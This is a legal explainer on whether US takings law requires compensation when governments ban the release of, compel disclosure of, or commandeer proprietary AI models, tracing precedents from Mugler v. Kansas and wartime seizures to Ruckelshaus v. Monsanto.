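# Takings claims when governments restrict, expose or seize proprietary AI models

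## What a taking is, and what kind of property a model is

A developer can bring a takings claim, which is a demand for payment under the United States Constitution, when a government interferes with an AI model the developer owns. Three kinds of government act can prompt such a claim. A release ban is an order or law that stops the developer from publishing, selling or offering the model, to everyone or to some users. Compelled disclosure requires the developer to reveal information about the model, either to a regulator in confidence or to the public. Commandeering forces the developer to hand the model over or make it available for the government's own use.

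Takings claims rest on the Takings Clause, which ends the Fifth Amendment: "nor shall private property be taken for public use, without just compensation." The Supreme Court has explained the Clause as a matter of fairness, saying that it keeps government from "forcing some people alone to bear public burdens" that the public as a whole ought to carry (quoted in Justia's annotated guide to the Clause, *Just Compensation*). The Clause binds the federal government directly and the states through the Fourteenth Amendment.

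Its wording also implies that the government may take property. The Supreme Court drew that conclusion in *Kohl v. United States* (1875), reasoning that a duty to pay for taken property implies a power to take it, as the Congressional Research Service recounts in *The Takings Clause of the Constitution* (2023). The government often takes property openly, through direct condemnation. It goes to court to acquire a strip of land for a highway, for example, and concedes that it owes the owner something. In inverse condemnation, the owner sues instead, arguing that the government has taken property without admitting it. A developer's complaint about a release ban or a disclosure law would normally be an inverse condemnation claim, and the parties would dispute whether the government owes anything at all.

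### How a court decides a claim

A court asks four questions. Does the claimant have private property? Did the government take it? Was the taking for a public use? How much must the government pay?

The Constitution does not define property. The Supreme Court looks to "existing rules or understandings" from another source, such as state law, as it did in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), which recognized trade secrets as property under the Takings Clause. In an article on whether the Clause covers patents, the legal scholar Robin Feldman complains that judges and academics have neglected the question of what counts as property more than the other three questions. Most takings cases concern land, which is clearly property, but whether an AI model is property is open to doubt.

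A government can take property in two ways. One is a per se taking, which requires payment whatever the government's purpose and however small the loss. In 1982 the Supreme Court held that a law requiring landlords to accept cable television equipment on their buildings was a per se taking, although the equipment filled only about one and a half cubic feet on each. A rule that removes all economically beneficial use of land is also a per se taking, under what lawyers call the total-wipeout rule. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, considers the other per se rules largely irrelevant to trade secrets. That is plausible for a disclosure law but less obviously right for commandeering, since ordering a company to hand over a copy of a model looks more like seizing a thing than regulating its use.

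Everything short of a per se taking goes through the test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. City of New York* (1978). New York City had refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build a 53-storey office tower on top of the station, because a landmarks law protected the building. The owner asked for compensation and lost. The Court weighed three things, and judges have weighed them ever since:

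- **Economic impact.** The judge compares what the owner lost with what the owner still has. The railway company lost its tower, but it could go on earning a reasonable return from trains, offices and concessions in the existing building, and the city let it transfer the unused building rights to other sites.
- **Interference with reasonable investment-backed expectations.** The question is what the owner could fairly count on, given the law in force, when it invested. Feldman's example is a company that spends a fortune planning a dam or a new drug and then fails to win approval, perhaps because the regulations changed. It gets nothing.
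- **The character of the government's action.** A physical invasion weighs towards a taking, and a general programme that spreads benefits and burdens weighs against one. A county that runs a drain across one farm is in a worse position than a county that forbids a pesticide on every farm.

No formula combines the three factors. The Court called these cases "essentially ad hoc, factual inquiries", and Musser says the meaning of the character factor is often mysterious. Feldman doubts that expectations should count at all, because an heir who invested nothing in a piece of land is still paid in full when the state condemns it.

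To measure the impact, a judge must first decide what property to compare the loss with. The Court requires judges to consider the "parcel as a whole", and in *Murr v. Wisconsin* (2017) it told them to define the parcel by the treatment of the land under state and local law, its physical characteristics and its prospective value. Those criteria give little guidance on software. A ban on releasing one model may destroy most of that model's value, but it takes a much smaller share of the value of the developer's whole family of models and the methods that produced them. The developer's case is therefore weaker if the judge treats the whole family and those methods as the relevant property.

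The public use requirement rarely blocks a taking. Courts defer heavily to legislatures on what counts as public use, and in *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005) five justices accepted even the transfer of private land to another private party under a plan to revive a depressed local economy. A government that took a model for national defence, or published facts about its safety, would have little trouble meeting the requirement. Giving one developer's model to a competitor outside any wider plan might be harder to justify, because the *Kelo* majority said such isolated transfers raise a suspicion of private purpose.

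What the government then owes is just compensation, normally fair market value: the price that a willing buyer would pay a willing seller.

### Which law protects a model

A model has several parts. The weights are the numbers learned during training, and together with the software that runs them they make up the working system. The other parts are the training code, the datasets the model learned from, and the training methods, meaning the know-how about what data to use and how to use it. Three bodies of law might protect these parts, though unevenly.

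Copyright covers original works by human authors, including code that people wrote. According to a law-firm article on the legal-commentary site Mondaq, it also covers documentation and parts of a user interface, but not functional matter such as a model's architecture or a training method. Weights fit badly because a mathematical procedure computes them and no person writes them. Musser concludes that they lack the human authorship that copyright requires. His conclusion follows closely from the general rule, but it is an inference, because the rulings that he and the Mondaq article describe concern what AI systems produce, such as pictures and text, and do not address the weights. Datasets are a mixed case because much of their content is often other people's text and images, and the developer's own contribution is choosing and cleaning it.

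Patents protect inventions that are new, useful and non-obvious, but AI developers face several obstacles to getting them. Abstract ideas cannot be patented, and examiners and courts have put many AI techniques in that category, which they consider mere formulas or algorithms. The application must name a human inventor. It must also describe the invention, and the patent office typically publishes it within 18 months of filing, which ends any secrecy. Musser argues more broadly that progress in AI comes mostly from better data curation, large spending on computing, management technique and accumulated know-how. Little of that is a discrete invention that an applicant could describe in a patent application.

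That leaves trade secrets, which developers have relied on for most of their protection. Information is a trade secret if it derives independent economic value from not being publicly known and its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret (Sokhansanj 2026, *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*). Protection requires no registration and has no fixed term. State statutes have long protected such information, and the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has done so since 2016.

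Closely held weights easily meet both conditions. They are expensive to produce, a rival who obtained them could avoid that expense, and the developer protects them with access controls and confidentiality agreements. A company that has posted its weights online for anyone to download no longer has a trade secret in them, though it may still have one in the data and methods used to produce them. What a commercial product shows its users is generally not secret either, but its internal workings may be.

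### Secrecy as the asset

Once the information in a trade secret becomes public, the owner loses the right for every purpose and against everyone. Forced publication can therefore destroy the property even if the government takes possession of nothing. Land, by contrast, is still there after the public has walked across it, a copyright survives publication, and a patent requires it.

Confidential inspection need not have this effect. If a regulator examines a training method and keeps it confidential, competitors know no more than before, and the information keeps its value and legal status. The agency might leak the material or later decide to release it, but until then the developer has not lost the asset. The first thing to find out about a disclosure law is therefore whether it requires disclosure to a regulator in confidence or to the public. Sokhansanj observes that rules which send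 information to regulators, or let a developer redact its secrets from public versions, reduce exposure to takings claims, though they may also reduce transparency.

Musser argues that AI developers have particular reason to fear even partial disclosure. An outsider who sees only a model's inputs and outputs can train a smaller model to imitate it for far less money, a technique known as model extraction or distillation. An outsider can also use targeted inputs to test whether particular data was used in training. And knowing how a developer gathers its data would help someone plant corrupted material online for the next model to learn from. Only this last danger depends on a disclosure. The other two require only access to the finished product, which a developer grants whenever it sells one, so they are better evidence that commercial use erodes these secrets than that a disclosure law would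 end them.

The three government acts affect this asset differently. Publication can destroy the trade secret. A release ban leaves the secret intact but deprives the developer of sales. Commandeering is harder to classify because the developer keeps what the government takes. Feldman notes the same feature in patents, since you can still use your invention after someone uses it without permission, but you no longer have your cow after someone takes it. Once the government has copied the weights, the developer still has a working model and, if the government keeps the copy safe, a trade secret. But the developer has lost control over the government's use of the model, and the land cases do not settle whether that is a seizure or something milder.

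### Whether the Clause covers patents

Some developers will also hold patents on particular techniques, and for those the first of the court's four questions has no settled answer.

The main appellate decision is *Zoltek Corporation v. United States* (2006), from the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears patent cases and most money claims against the United States. Zoltek owned a patent on methods of making carbon-fibre sheets and said that the government and its contractor, Lockheed Martin, had used them for the F-22 fighter. Section 1498 of title 28 of the U.S. Code lets a patent owner sue the United States for "reasonable and entire compensation" when the government uses an invention without a licence. But some of the manufacturing took place in Japan, and the court held that the statute applied only if every step of the method was carried out in the United States. The trial judge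 had told Zoltek to plead a taking instead, but the Federal Circuit rejected that route. It relied on *Schillinger v. United States* (1894), in which the Supreme Court treated patent infringement by the government as a tort, a civil wrong for which Congress had not allowed the government to be sued in the Court of Claims. The Federal Circuit added that if the Constitution already gave patent owners a claim, Congress would not have needed to create one by statute in 1910.

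In a footnote, they also acknowledged that interference with trade secrets could be a taking under *Monsanto*, but said they had to follow *Schillinger* until the Supreme Court overruled it, whether or not the two decisions were consistent.

*Zoltek* is weaker authority than it looks, because the full Federal Circuit reopened the case in 2012, found that the statute might cover Zoltek's claim after all, and vacated the takings ruling as unnecessary. In *Golden v. United States* (2020), a Federal Circuit panel described the old analysis as persuasive but not binding, then adopted its conclusion that a patent owner who complains of government infringement must sue under section 1498 rather than claim a taking. That holding concerns which claims a particular court may hear, and it does not require a finding that a patent is something less than private property.

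The Supreme Court has not decided whether the Takings Clause covers patents. In *Oil States Energy Services v. Greene's Energy Group* (2018), it upheld a procedure that lets the patent office cancel patents it has already issued, and it described a patent as a "public franchise", a right that exists because the government chose to grant it. But the majority warned against inferring that patents fall outside the Takings Clause, in a passage that the takings-law blog inversecondemnation quotes at length.

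Scholars disagree about whether the Takings Clause protects patents. Feldman argues that it protects rights which exist independently of government, chiefly in land and movable goods, and that patents were never among them. She fears that if patents were covered, every reform of patent law would bring a wave of claims. Adam Mossoff, whose work she answers, reads the history as supporting protection for patents. Cheung, in *Exploring Patent Takings After Oil States*, would extend regulatory takings doctrine to patents that the patent office cancels. Lower courts have tended to side with Feldman. In *Christy, Inc. v. United States* (2019), the Court of Federal Claims held that patent rights are not property under the Clause.

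For an AI developer, the practical stakes are smaller than the theoretical ones. If the government uses a patented technique, the developer can seek compensation under section 1498, under which courts have awarded royalties of 7.5 or 10 per cent. Section 1498 does not extend to secret weights. For those the developer would have to rely on *Monsanto* and the Constitution, so its claim under the Takings Clause is at present clearer for the weights, which patent law protects least, than for patented techniques.

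### What an owner can ask a court to do

The remedy depends on which government has acted. The United States can be sued only where Congress has consented. For takings, Congress consented in the Tucker Act, which allows claims founded on the Constitution, federal statutes or contracts, but excludes torts. Owners bring these claims in the Court of Federal Claims, and appeals go to the Federal Circuit. District courts may also hear smaller claims. The Court of Federal Claims awards money but generally does not issue injunctions, so a developer that wins there is compensated while the government's act remains in force.

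Claims against local governments became easier to bring in 2019. A township in Pennsylvania had ordered Rose Mary Knick to open a small graveyard on her land to the public during the day, and a 1985 precedent required her to seek compensation in state court before suing in federal court. The Supreme Court overruled that precedent by five votes to four. According to SCOTUSblog's *Knick v. Township of Scott, Pennsylvania*, the Court held that a government violates the Clause as soon as it takes property without paying, and that the owner may go to federal court at once. Owners can also still sue in state court, since every state except Ohio provides an action for inverse condemnation, according to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Knick v. Twp. of Scott*.

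State governments are harder to sue for money in federal court because they claim immunity under the Eleventh Amendment. Feldman reads the Supreme Court as having rejected that defence in takings cases, but she notes that several appeals courts have disagreed. A developer that objects to a state law may therefore seek an injunction against the official who would enforce it. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did this in December 2025 when it sued California's attorney general over a law on training data.

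Courts rarely block takings with injunctions, because the Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes but does not forbid the taking. Injunctions are available mainly when a law takes property and gives the owner no way to be paid. Musser cites a federal appeals court decision that struck down a Massachusetts statute on tobacco ingredients for this reason, and he advises legislators to include a compensation procedure in any AI disclosure law. A court would then have much less reason to strike the law down and could leave the parties to argue about how much the government owes.

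A valid taking is thus lawful as long as the government pays. Acting without legal authority is a different wrong. As the Congressional Research Service explains, the government can take property only when it is legitimately exercising its authority. Suppose a federal agency ordered a developer to keep a model off the market and no statute gave the agency that power. The developer could ask a court to set the order aside, and offering fair market value would not make the order lawful. A developer that sues for compensation instead accepts that the government was entitled to make the order. The two claims can also belong in different courts. A district court can block an unlawful order but ordinarily cannot award a large sum against the United States. The Court of Federal Claims can award that sum but will generally leave the order in place.

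## 1887 to 1979: bans, wartime seizures and secrecy orders

Between 1887 and 1979, American courts developed a distinction that appears in most later arguments about takings. The government usually owed nothing when it stopped an owner from using property harmfully, but it had to pay when it took property for public use. The early cases concerned breweries, brickyards and coal. Courts then faced the same question in wartime about factories, mines and oil terminals, and Congress passed statutes to pay some owners of inventions that the government used, kept secret or barred from patenting.

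### Breweries and brickyards

Peter Mugler built a brewery in Salina, Kansas, for $10,000 in 1877, when brewing was legal. In 1880 Kansas voters amended the state constitution to prohibit making or selling alcoholic drink except for medical, scientific and mechanical purposes, and a statute put the ban into force in May 1881. Both sides agreed that the brewery was worth $10,000 for making beer and at most $2,500 for anything else. Mugler kept operating without a permit, and a Kansas court fined him $100 in each of two prosecutions. The U.S. Supreme Court decided his appeals in *Mugler v. Kansas* in December 1887, together with a separately argued case about another brewery.

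A year earlier, a federal judge named Brewer had ruled that the same Kansas laws took a brewer's property, because a state could not prohibit a legal business without paying compensation, according to a summary from Oxford University Press, *State of Kansas v. Walruff*. Mugler's lawyer accepted that Kansas could ban the sale of liquor and the manufacture of dynamite. But he argued that no legislature could stop a man from brewing beer for his own use or for export, and that Kansas had deprived Mugler of a building he had put up lawfully.

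The justices rejected both arguments. They left the legislature to judge whether private brewing would undermine prohibition, and observed that the scheme might fail if every citizen could make his own drink. On the loss of value, they distinguished eminent domain from the police power. Eminent domain is the power to take property for public use, and a government that uses it must pay. The police power is a state's general authority to protect public health, safety and morals, and everyone holds property subject to it. They wrote that a ban on a harmful use "cannot, in any just sense, be deemed a taking". Mugler still owned his brewery and could sell it or use it for any lawful purpose. He could not rely on the law of 1877 either, since Kansas had never promised to leave it unchanged.

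The justices drew on older decisions to support the distinction. The Court had upheld Kentucky's punishment of a man for selling a patented oil that caught fire at too low a temperature, because the patent kept rivals from copying the invention but gave no right to sell a dangerous product. The Court had also let an Illinois village shut down a fertiliser company's operations, although the company's charter expressly authorised them. Mugler relied on a Wisconsin case in which the Court had required compensation for a man whose land was permanently flooded by a dam. The justices answered that the flooding had in effect put the land to public use, whereas Kansas was not putting Mugler's brewery to public use.

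The Court in *Mugler* also said that courts must look at the substance of a law and should strike down one that claims to protect health or safety but has no real connection with either. The decision was formally about due process under the Fourteenth Amendment, because the Court had not yet applied the just-compensation rule to the states. But later judges treated it as the source of what is now called the harm-prevention defence to a takings claim.

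Justice Stephen Field dissented in part. He agreed that Kansas could ban the sale of liquor made in the state, but he objected to a section of the statute that required officers to destroy the liquor, bottles and glasses found in an illegal brewery. If closing the brewery ended the danger, he could not see why the state needed to smash bottles that had many lawful uses, or pour away liquor that the same law allowed people to sell for medicine. He thought a government may go only as far as the danger requires. A developer could make a similar objection if an agency ordered it to delete a model when taking the model off the market would have been enough. But the majority upheld the destruction clause in 1887.

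Los Angeles went further than Kansas by banning a business that nobody thought harmful in itself. Joseph Hadacheck had bought land for its clay and built a brickworks on it. The city later annexed the land and banned brickmaking in the district. Quimbee's *Hadacheck v. Sebastian*, a case summary for law students, puts the land's value at as much as $800,000 for commercial use and under $60,000 for housing.

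Hadacheck also lost. In *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a city may treat a brickyard as a nuisance in one neighbourhood even if it would be unobjectionable elsewhere. Hadacheck had operated there lawfully, but that gave him no permanent right to continue, since otherwise the first business to arrive could hold back a growing city. The Court left open whether Los Angeles could have stopped him from digging up the clay and carrying it away to make bricks somewhere else, though it doubted that the city could. The ordinance had barred the most profitable use of the clay, but he could still try to use it in another way.

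### Coal, cedars and eagle feathers

Under the reasoning of these cases, an owner could lose nearly everything without payment as long as the legislature had reasonable grounds for calling the use harmful. The Court retreated from that position in a dispute over coal. In 1878 the Pennsylvania Coal Company sold the surface of some land but kept the right to mine everything underneath, and the buyer accepted the risk that the ground might sink. In 1921 Pennsylvania passed the Kohler Act, which forbade mining anthracite in ways that would make houses subside. When the company announced it would mine under the Mahon family's house, the family sued to stop it.

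In *Pennsylvania Coal Co. v. Mahon* (1922), Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes ruled for the company. He accepted that government could hardly go on if it had to pay for every loss of value caused by a change in the law. But he also wrote, in a line lawyers still quote, that "if regulation goes too far it will be recognized as a taking".

Holmes gave several reasons for thinking that Pennsylvania had gone too far. The right to mine coal is valuable only if the owner can mine it at a profit, so making profitable mining impossible had nearly the same effect as confiscating the coal. The public interest in a single private house was small, and the company could protect the people inside by giving them notice, which it had done. The Act generally did not apply where one person owned both the house and the coal, so its purpose could hardly have been to protect everyone from falling buildings. The surface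 owners had never paid for the right to have their land held up, and Holmes saw no reason to give them more than they had bought.

Holmes distinguished an earlier law that required mine owners to leave a pillar of coal along their boundaries. The law protected miners from flooding if the neighbouring mine was abandoned, and every owner who gave up some coal also benefited from the neighbour's pillar. Holmes called this an "average reciprocity of advantage".

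In his dissent (U.S. Supreme Court, 1922), Louis Brandeis clearly stated the harm-prevention defence. He pointed out that the coal company stayed in possession and that Pennsylvania neither appropriated the coal nor used it. If the danger passed, the state would have to lift the restriction. He also objected to measuring the loss against the coal alone, because an owner should not gain rights against the public by splitting land into surface and underground parts and selling one of them. He compared the loss with the value of the whole property, an early form of the relevant-parcel question judges now ask under the *Penn Central* test.

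Brandeis then gave the example of coal that would release poisonous gas when mined. He thought nobody would require the state to buy the coal field before stopping the mining, and he asked why subsidence should be different. Holmes did not answer the example directly. His reasoning suggests that he would have treated gas differently, since it threatens everyone nearby, and the people it might kill did not agree to bear that risk when they bought their homes. On that reading, *Mahon* is a stronger precedent for a developer whose model inconveniences its customers than for one whose model endangers strangers. It is also a weak precedent for compensation, because the suit was between a family and a company, and the company won permission to mine without any order that Pennsylvania pay anyone.

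Six years later the Court allowed a state to destroy property outright. Virginia's apple orchards suffered from cedar rust, a fungus that lives alternately on red cedars and apple trees. It ruins the apples but barely harms the cedars, and the only practicable way to control it was to cut down every infected cedar within two miles of an orchard. A Virginia statute required this when the state entomologist investigated at the request of ten local landowners and found that the trees were a threat. The Miller family had to cut down many ornamental cedars. A court allowed them $100 for removal costs and let them keep the wood, but gave them nothing for the value of the standing trees or the drop in their land's value.

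Justice Harlan Fiske Stone, writing for the Court in *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), upheld the order. He reasoned that the state had to choose between two kinds of property, and that doing nothing would also have been a choice, to sacrifice the orchards. Virginia had many millions of dollars invested in apples, while cedars had little commercial value. Stone said he did not need to decide whether an infected cedar was a nuisance in the ordinary legal sense.

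That last step extended the harm-prevention defence well beyond *Mugler*. The Millers had done nothing the public regarded as wrong, and their trees were dangerous only because other people had planted orchards nearby. Fischel (2004), in *The Law and Economics of Cedar-Apple Rust*, notes that many scholars see the case as the end of a firm line between public and private action. The case is hard to reconcile with Holmes's warning in *Mahon* that a strong public desire for improvement does not excuse the government from paying. Probably the best way to reconcile them is the point in Stone's opinion that the two kinds of tree could not safely stand near each other. *Miller* therefore gives a government less help where a cheaper precaution would protect both interests.

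*Andrus v. Allard* (1979) is the closest of these cases to a release ban, because the government banned sales but left owners in possession. Under two federal statutes protecting eagles and migratory birds, Interior Department regulations prohibited the sale of feathers and other parts, even from birds killed legally before the law protected them. Dealers in Native American artefacts that contained old feathers could keep and transport their stock but no longer sell it. After the government prosecuted two of them, the dealers sued, and a lower court found that such a ban would violate their property rights.

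Justice William Brennan, writing for the Supreme Court, disagreed. He reasoned that Congress could reasonably ban all sales because nobody can reliably tell an old feather from a new one, and a legal market in old feathers would give people a reason to kill more birds. The dealers proposed a narrower rule letting them document the age of each artefact, but Brennan replied that Congress could choose the method it thought most effective.

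On the takings claim, Brennan compared ownership to a bundle of rights. An owner may possess a thing, use it, give it away or sell it, and losing one "strand" is not a taking if the owner keeps the rest. The dealers did not have to surrender anything, and nobody physically interfered with their goods. They lost the most profitable use of the artefacts but could still, for example, charge people admission to see them. Brennan gave little weight to lost future profits because they depend on predictions that courts are poorly placed to make.

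*Andrus* helps a government that bans the sale of a model, particularly if the developer may still use it internally. The comparison is imperfect because an eagle-feather headdress keeps its cultural and personal value in a private collection, while a developer builds a commercial model mainly to sell access to it. A judge who accepted that distinction would still have to reconcile it with *Mugler* and *Hadacheck*, where the owners had also invested to make something for sale and lost.

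### Wartime property: who paid and who did not

War made it harder to separate stopping a use of property from taking the property, because the government had urgent reasons to do both. It paid most reliably when it occupied the property itself. In June 1942 the United States condemned the temporary use of building space occupied by General Motors for military purposes. The company tore out its bins and fixtures to hand over the space within eleven days, and the government proposed to pay the ordinary rental value. In 1945 the U.S. Supreme Court held that a long-term rent was a poor guide to what a company loses when it must leave at short notice, and it let General Motors use moving costs as evidence of what a short occupancy was worth.

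In November 1942 the government went to court to take over the Kimball Laundry Company's plant in Omaha for the Army. As Justice Felix Frankfurter recounted, the initial term ended in June 1943, but the Army could extend it. Kimball had no other plant, so it stopped serving its regular customers. The parties agreed that the government owed rent for the building and machinery, but disputed whether it also had to pay for the loss of customers who might not return.

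When a government permanently takes a shop, it does not normally pay for the goodwill of the business, because the owner can try to move the customers to another site. In a temporary taking, the owner has to wait for the old site to be returned. The U.S. Supreme Court therefore held in 1949 that Kimball could recover for any loss of value as a going concern that it could prove. A jury could consider evidence that would persuade a buyer that the delivery routes had value, such as past earnings and spending to win business. The Court capped the payment at the value of controlling the routes during the taking.

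Government control of a business can be a taking even when the owner's managers keep running it. In May 1943 President Roosevelt seized the nation's coal mines to prevent a strike. The Pewee Coal Company's managers continued to run its mine, but they acted for the government and had to fly the American flag and post notices announcing government possession. The mine lost money, partly because of extra payments to the miners that the War Labor Board had recommended. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951) the Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the company could recover that part of the loss, which came to $2,241.26. Four of the five reasoned that a government that takes over a business takes on the risk of losses along with the chance of profits. Justice Stanley Reed, the fifth vote, would have held the government liable only for losses that its own decisions had caused.

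*Pewee* is useful to a developer that keeps operating its own model under government orders. It also shows that a finding of a taking may bring the owner little money, since just compensation covers the owner's loss and the coal company could prove only a small one.

In other wartime cases the government refused to pay for much larger losses. As Japanese troops approached Manila in December 1941, the United States Army ordered the demolition of oil terminals belonging to Caltex and other companies to keep the enemy from using them. Army engineers blew up the terminals on December 31. After the war the government paid for the companies' fuel stocks and transport equipment but not for the terminals.

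The Supreme Court upheld the government's refusal to pay for the destroyed terminals in *United States v. Caltex* (1952). The majority relied on an old common-law rule that officials facing an immediate disaster could destroy some property to save the rest. The usual example is a house that firefighters blow up to stop a fire from spreading. Holmes had mentioned the same example in *Mahon* and doubted whether it rested on principle as much as on tradition. The majority distinguished cases from earlier wars, in which the Army had to pay for private steamboats it took for transport, because in Manila the Army only wanted to keep the terminals from the Japanese. Justices Hugo Black and William O. Douglas dissented, and Douglas argued that if the whole country benefits from the loss of one owner's property, the whole country should pay for it.

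This wartime-necessity defence is narrower than harm prevention because it depends on an emergency that leaves no time for ordinary procedures. It is also broader because it does not require the owner to have done anything harmful. An oil terminal in peacetime is a lawful and useful business. An official who destroyed the only copy of a model minutes before a hostile state could steal it would have a plausible argument from *Caltex*, but an agency that spent six months considering an export rule would not.

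*United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) is the hardest of the wartime cases to justify. In October 1942 the War Production Board, which allocated materials for the war effort, ordered gold mines it considered non-essential to close. The Board wanted to save equipment and hoped that skilled miners would move to mines producing copper and other metals needed for the war. It did not consider gold mining a danger to the public. The closures lasted until mid-1945. The mining companies won compensation in the Court of Claims, but the Supreme Court reversed the award.

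Justice Harold Burton, writing for the Court, reasoned that the government had not taken possession of the gold mines, since it had not occupied them, used them or taken their equipment. The order was also temporary, and Burton thought its economic burden minor compared with the loss of life and freedom that people suffer in war without compensation. Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented. He argued that the order affected the owners just as temporary government possession would have, because a gold mine's only use is mining gold.

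Harlan had the stronger argument about economic effect. In a sense the government benefited from closing the mines, since it hoped to get the miners' labour for other work. But possession matters to a court apart from the size of the owner's loss, because a government that occupies a laundry has obtained something it would otherwise have had to rent, and the rent gives the court a starting point for the award. If every closure order had also required compensation, the Treasury would have owed money to a large part of American industry during the war.

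Under these cases, an agency that ran a developer's model for its own purposes would be closer to the Army in the Kimball plant, and one that ordered the model off the market would be closer to the War Production Board. The first comparison is imperfect because the laundry could not serve its customers while the Army had the machines, but a developer may still be able to serve its customers while the government runs a copy of the model.

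### The steel mills and the need for legal authority

Whether the official had the power to act at all is a separate question. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take over most of the country's steel mills because a strike was about to stop production. The companies asked a court to give the mills back. The government argued that the President had inherent power to protect the supply of weapons, and that the companies could seek compensation afterwards.

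The Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). Justice Black found that neither a statute nor the Constitution authorised the seizure. When Congress revised labour law in 1947, it considered letting the President seize plants in labour disputes but decided against it. Other statutes, including the Defense Production Act of 1950, allowed the government to acquire property, but Truman had not met their conditions. His lawyers described the procedure in the 1950 Act as too cumbersome for the crisis.

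Black also explained why a later payment might not have been an adequate remedy. Earlier cases had cast doubt on whether owners could recover in the Court of Claims when officials took their property unlawfully, so an owner risked losing the use of the property and then being denied compensation because the taking was unauthorised. Douglas argued in his concurrence that only Congress could authorise the seizure, because the government must pay for property it seizes and only Congress can appropriate the money.

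### Statutes that paid for inventions

Patents were easier for Congress to handle, because an inventor files a document describing what the government wants to use or hide. In 1918, after the Supreme Court had allowed a patent owner to sue a shipbuilder working for the Navy, Congress widened the statute that is now section 1498, the one at issue in the carbon-fibre case. From then on, an owner whose patent was used in work for the government had to sue the government, and could not get an injunction that would delay the contractor. Congress added a similar remedy for copyright owners in 1960.

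In practice section 1498 works like a compulsory licence. *Leesona Corp. v. United States* (1979) concerned patented batteries that the military had bought from another supplier. The Court of Claims allowed a 10 per cent royalty but refused to add the punitive damages that a private infringer might face. Applying eminent domain law, it reasoned that the government owed what the patent owner had lost, and that lawful government use was not a wrong to punish. Some people cannot claim, including government employees who were in a position to order or influence the use of the invention.

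Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the head of the patent office must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. In peacetime an order lasts for up to a year, but the government can renew it repeatedly. An inventor who publishes anyway can lose the patent application and any claim for compensation, and can be imprisoned if convicted.

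The right to compensation arises once the patent office tells the applicant that it would have allowed the patent if not for the secrecy order. The applicant can then ask the agency responsible to pay for damage the order caused and for any use the government made of the invention after learning of it from the application. If they cannot agree, the agency may pay up to 75 per cent of what it considers fair, and the applicant may sue for the rest.

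Secrecy made it hard for inventors to bring claims. When Otto Halpern, a physicist who had invented a way to hide objects from radar, asked for compensation, the government argued that a trial would reveal state secrets. In *Halpern v. United States* (1958), a federal appeals court allowed the case to go forward behind closed doors if the trial judge could protect the information, since the right to compensation would otherwise mean little. In *Constant v. United States* (1980), the Court of Claims required an inventor to show actual damage caused by the secrecy order. This is difficult because an inventor who is forbidden to look for customers has no evidence of lost sales.

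Congress treated nuclear inventions more severely. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 prohibited patents on inventions useful only for making fissionable material or for atomic weapons. It revoked existing patents of that kind and promised their owners just compensation. The 1954 Act again let private inventors patent methods of producing nuclear material, but kept the ban for weapons. It also allowed the Atomic Energy Commission to license certain important civilian patents to others, with a reasonable royalty for the owner.

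Claimants applied to the Commission, which took advice from a Patent Compensation Board. The Commission had to consider how new and useful the invention was and how much of its development the federal government had funded, and it could also consider what the owner had spent. The best-known claim came from Enrico Fermi and his Italian colleagues, who had discovered in Rome in 1934 that slowing neutrons makes nuclear reactions much more likely. They held an American patent on the process. In 1953 the government awarded them only $300,000, although the wartime reactors had depended on it.

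These statutes are evidence that Congress could restrict dangerous knowledge and pay some of the people who lost by it. They do not prove that the Constitution required the payments, and they left out many possible claimants. The Invention Secrecy Act compensates people who have applied for a patent, so a company that keeps its methods secret instead has no claim under it. The Atomic Energy Acts also restricted the communication of nuclear weapons information whether or not anyone had sought a patent, and they created no general right to payment for people whose own ideas they restricted.

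## 1984: Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto makes trade secrets constitutional property

In 1984, in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.*, a dispute about pesticide safety tests, the U.S. Supreme Court squarely held for the first time that the Takings Clause can protect a trade secret as private property. But Monsanto gained much less than it had asked for, because it had a possible claim only for data it had submitted during the six years when Congress promised to keep such data confidential.

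### Why the government held Monsanto's data

Monsanto, a chemical manufacturer, was one of a fairly small group of companies that invented new active ingredients for pesticides. Developing one typically cost $5 million to $15 million a year for several years, and a company might wait 14 to 22 years for any return. The average company tested about 20,000 chemicals for each one it brought to market, and Monsanto tested about 10,000. No company could sell a pesticide until the federal government registered it, and applicants had to submit test data. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million producing the health, safety and environmental data it submitted.

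After registration, Monsanto continued to use the data to develop further products. It kept the data under tight security because a rival that had them could skip much of the research. The government could help a rival by publishing the data or by relying on them, without disclosing them, when deciding whether to approve the rival's product, and Monsanto objected to both.

The Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA), passed in 1947, at first dealt mainly with registration and labels. It barred officials from disclosing a product's formula but had no rule on disclosing safety data. In practice, the Department of Agriculture, which administered the law, did not publish that data.

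Congress rewrote the Act in 1972, after public concern about pesticides had grown and the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had taken over administering it. An applicant could now mark parts of its submission as trade secrets, and the EPA could not publish material that it agreed was secret. If the agency disagreed, the applicant could ask a federal court to decide. The EPA could use one company's data to approve another company's similar product if the second company offered to pay the first. If the data were trade secrets, the agency also needed the first company's consent.

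Congress had not defined "trade secrets" in the Act, and the EPA thought the term covered little more than formulas and manufacturing processes. Companies sued, and several courts ruled that safety data could qualify too, which stopped the agency from publishing or reusing much of what it had.

In 1978 Congress replaced much of this secrecy with time limits and payment. A company that registered a new active ingredient got exclusive use of its data for ten years from the first registration. Other data submitted since the start of 1970 could support a rival's application for fifteen years after submission if the rival offered to share the cost. If they could not agree on a price, either company could begin binding arbitration, and courts could review the arbitrator's decision only for fraud or similar misconduct. A data owner that refused to take part in the arbitration forfeited its payment.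 Once these periods ended, the EPA could use the data freely.

The 1978 amendments also opened safety data to the public even where publication would reveal trade secrets. The EPA could release manufacturing processes and some details of inert ingredients only if it first found that disclosure was necessary to prevent an unreasonable risk to health or the environment. It also needed the owner's consent before giving data to foreign or multinational pesticide companies. Congress provided no payment for owners whose data the EPA published.

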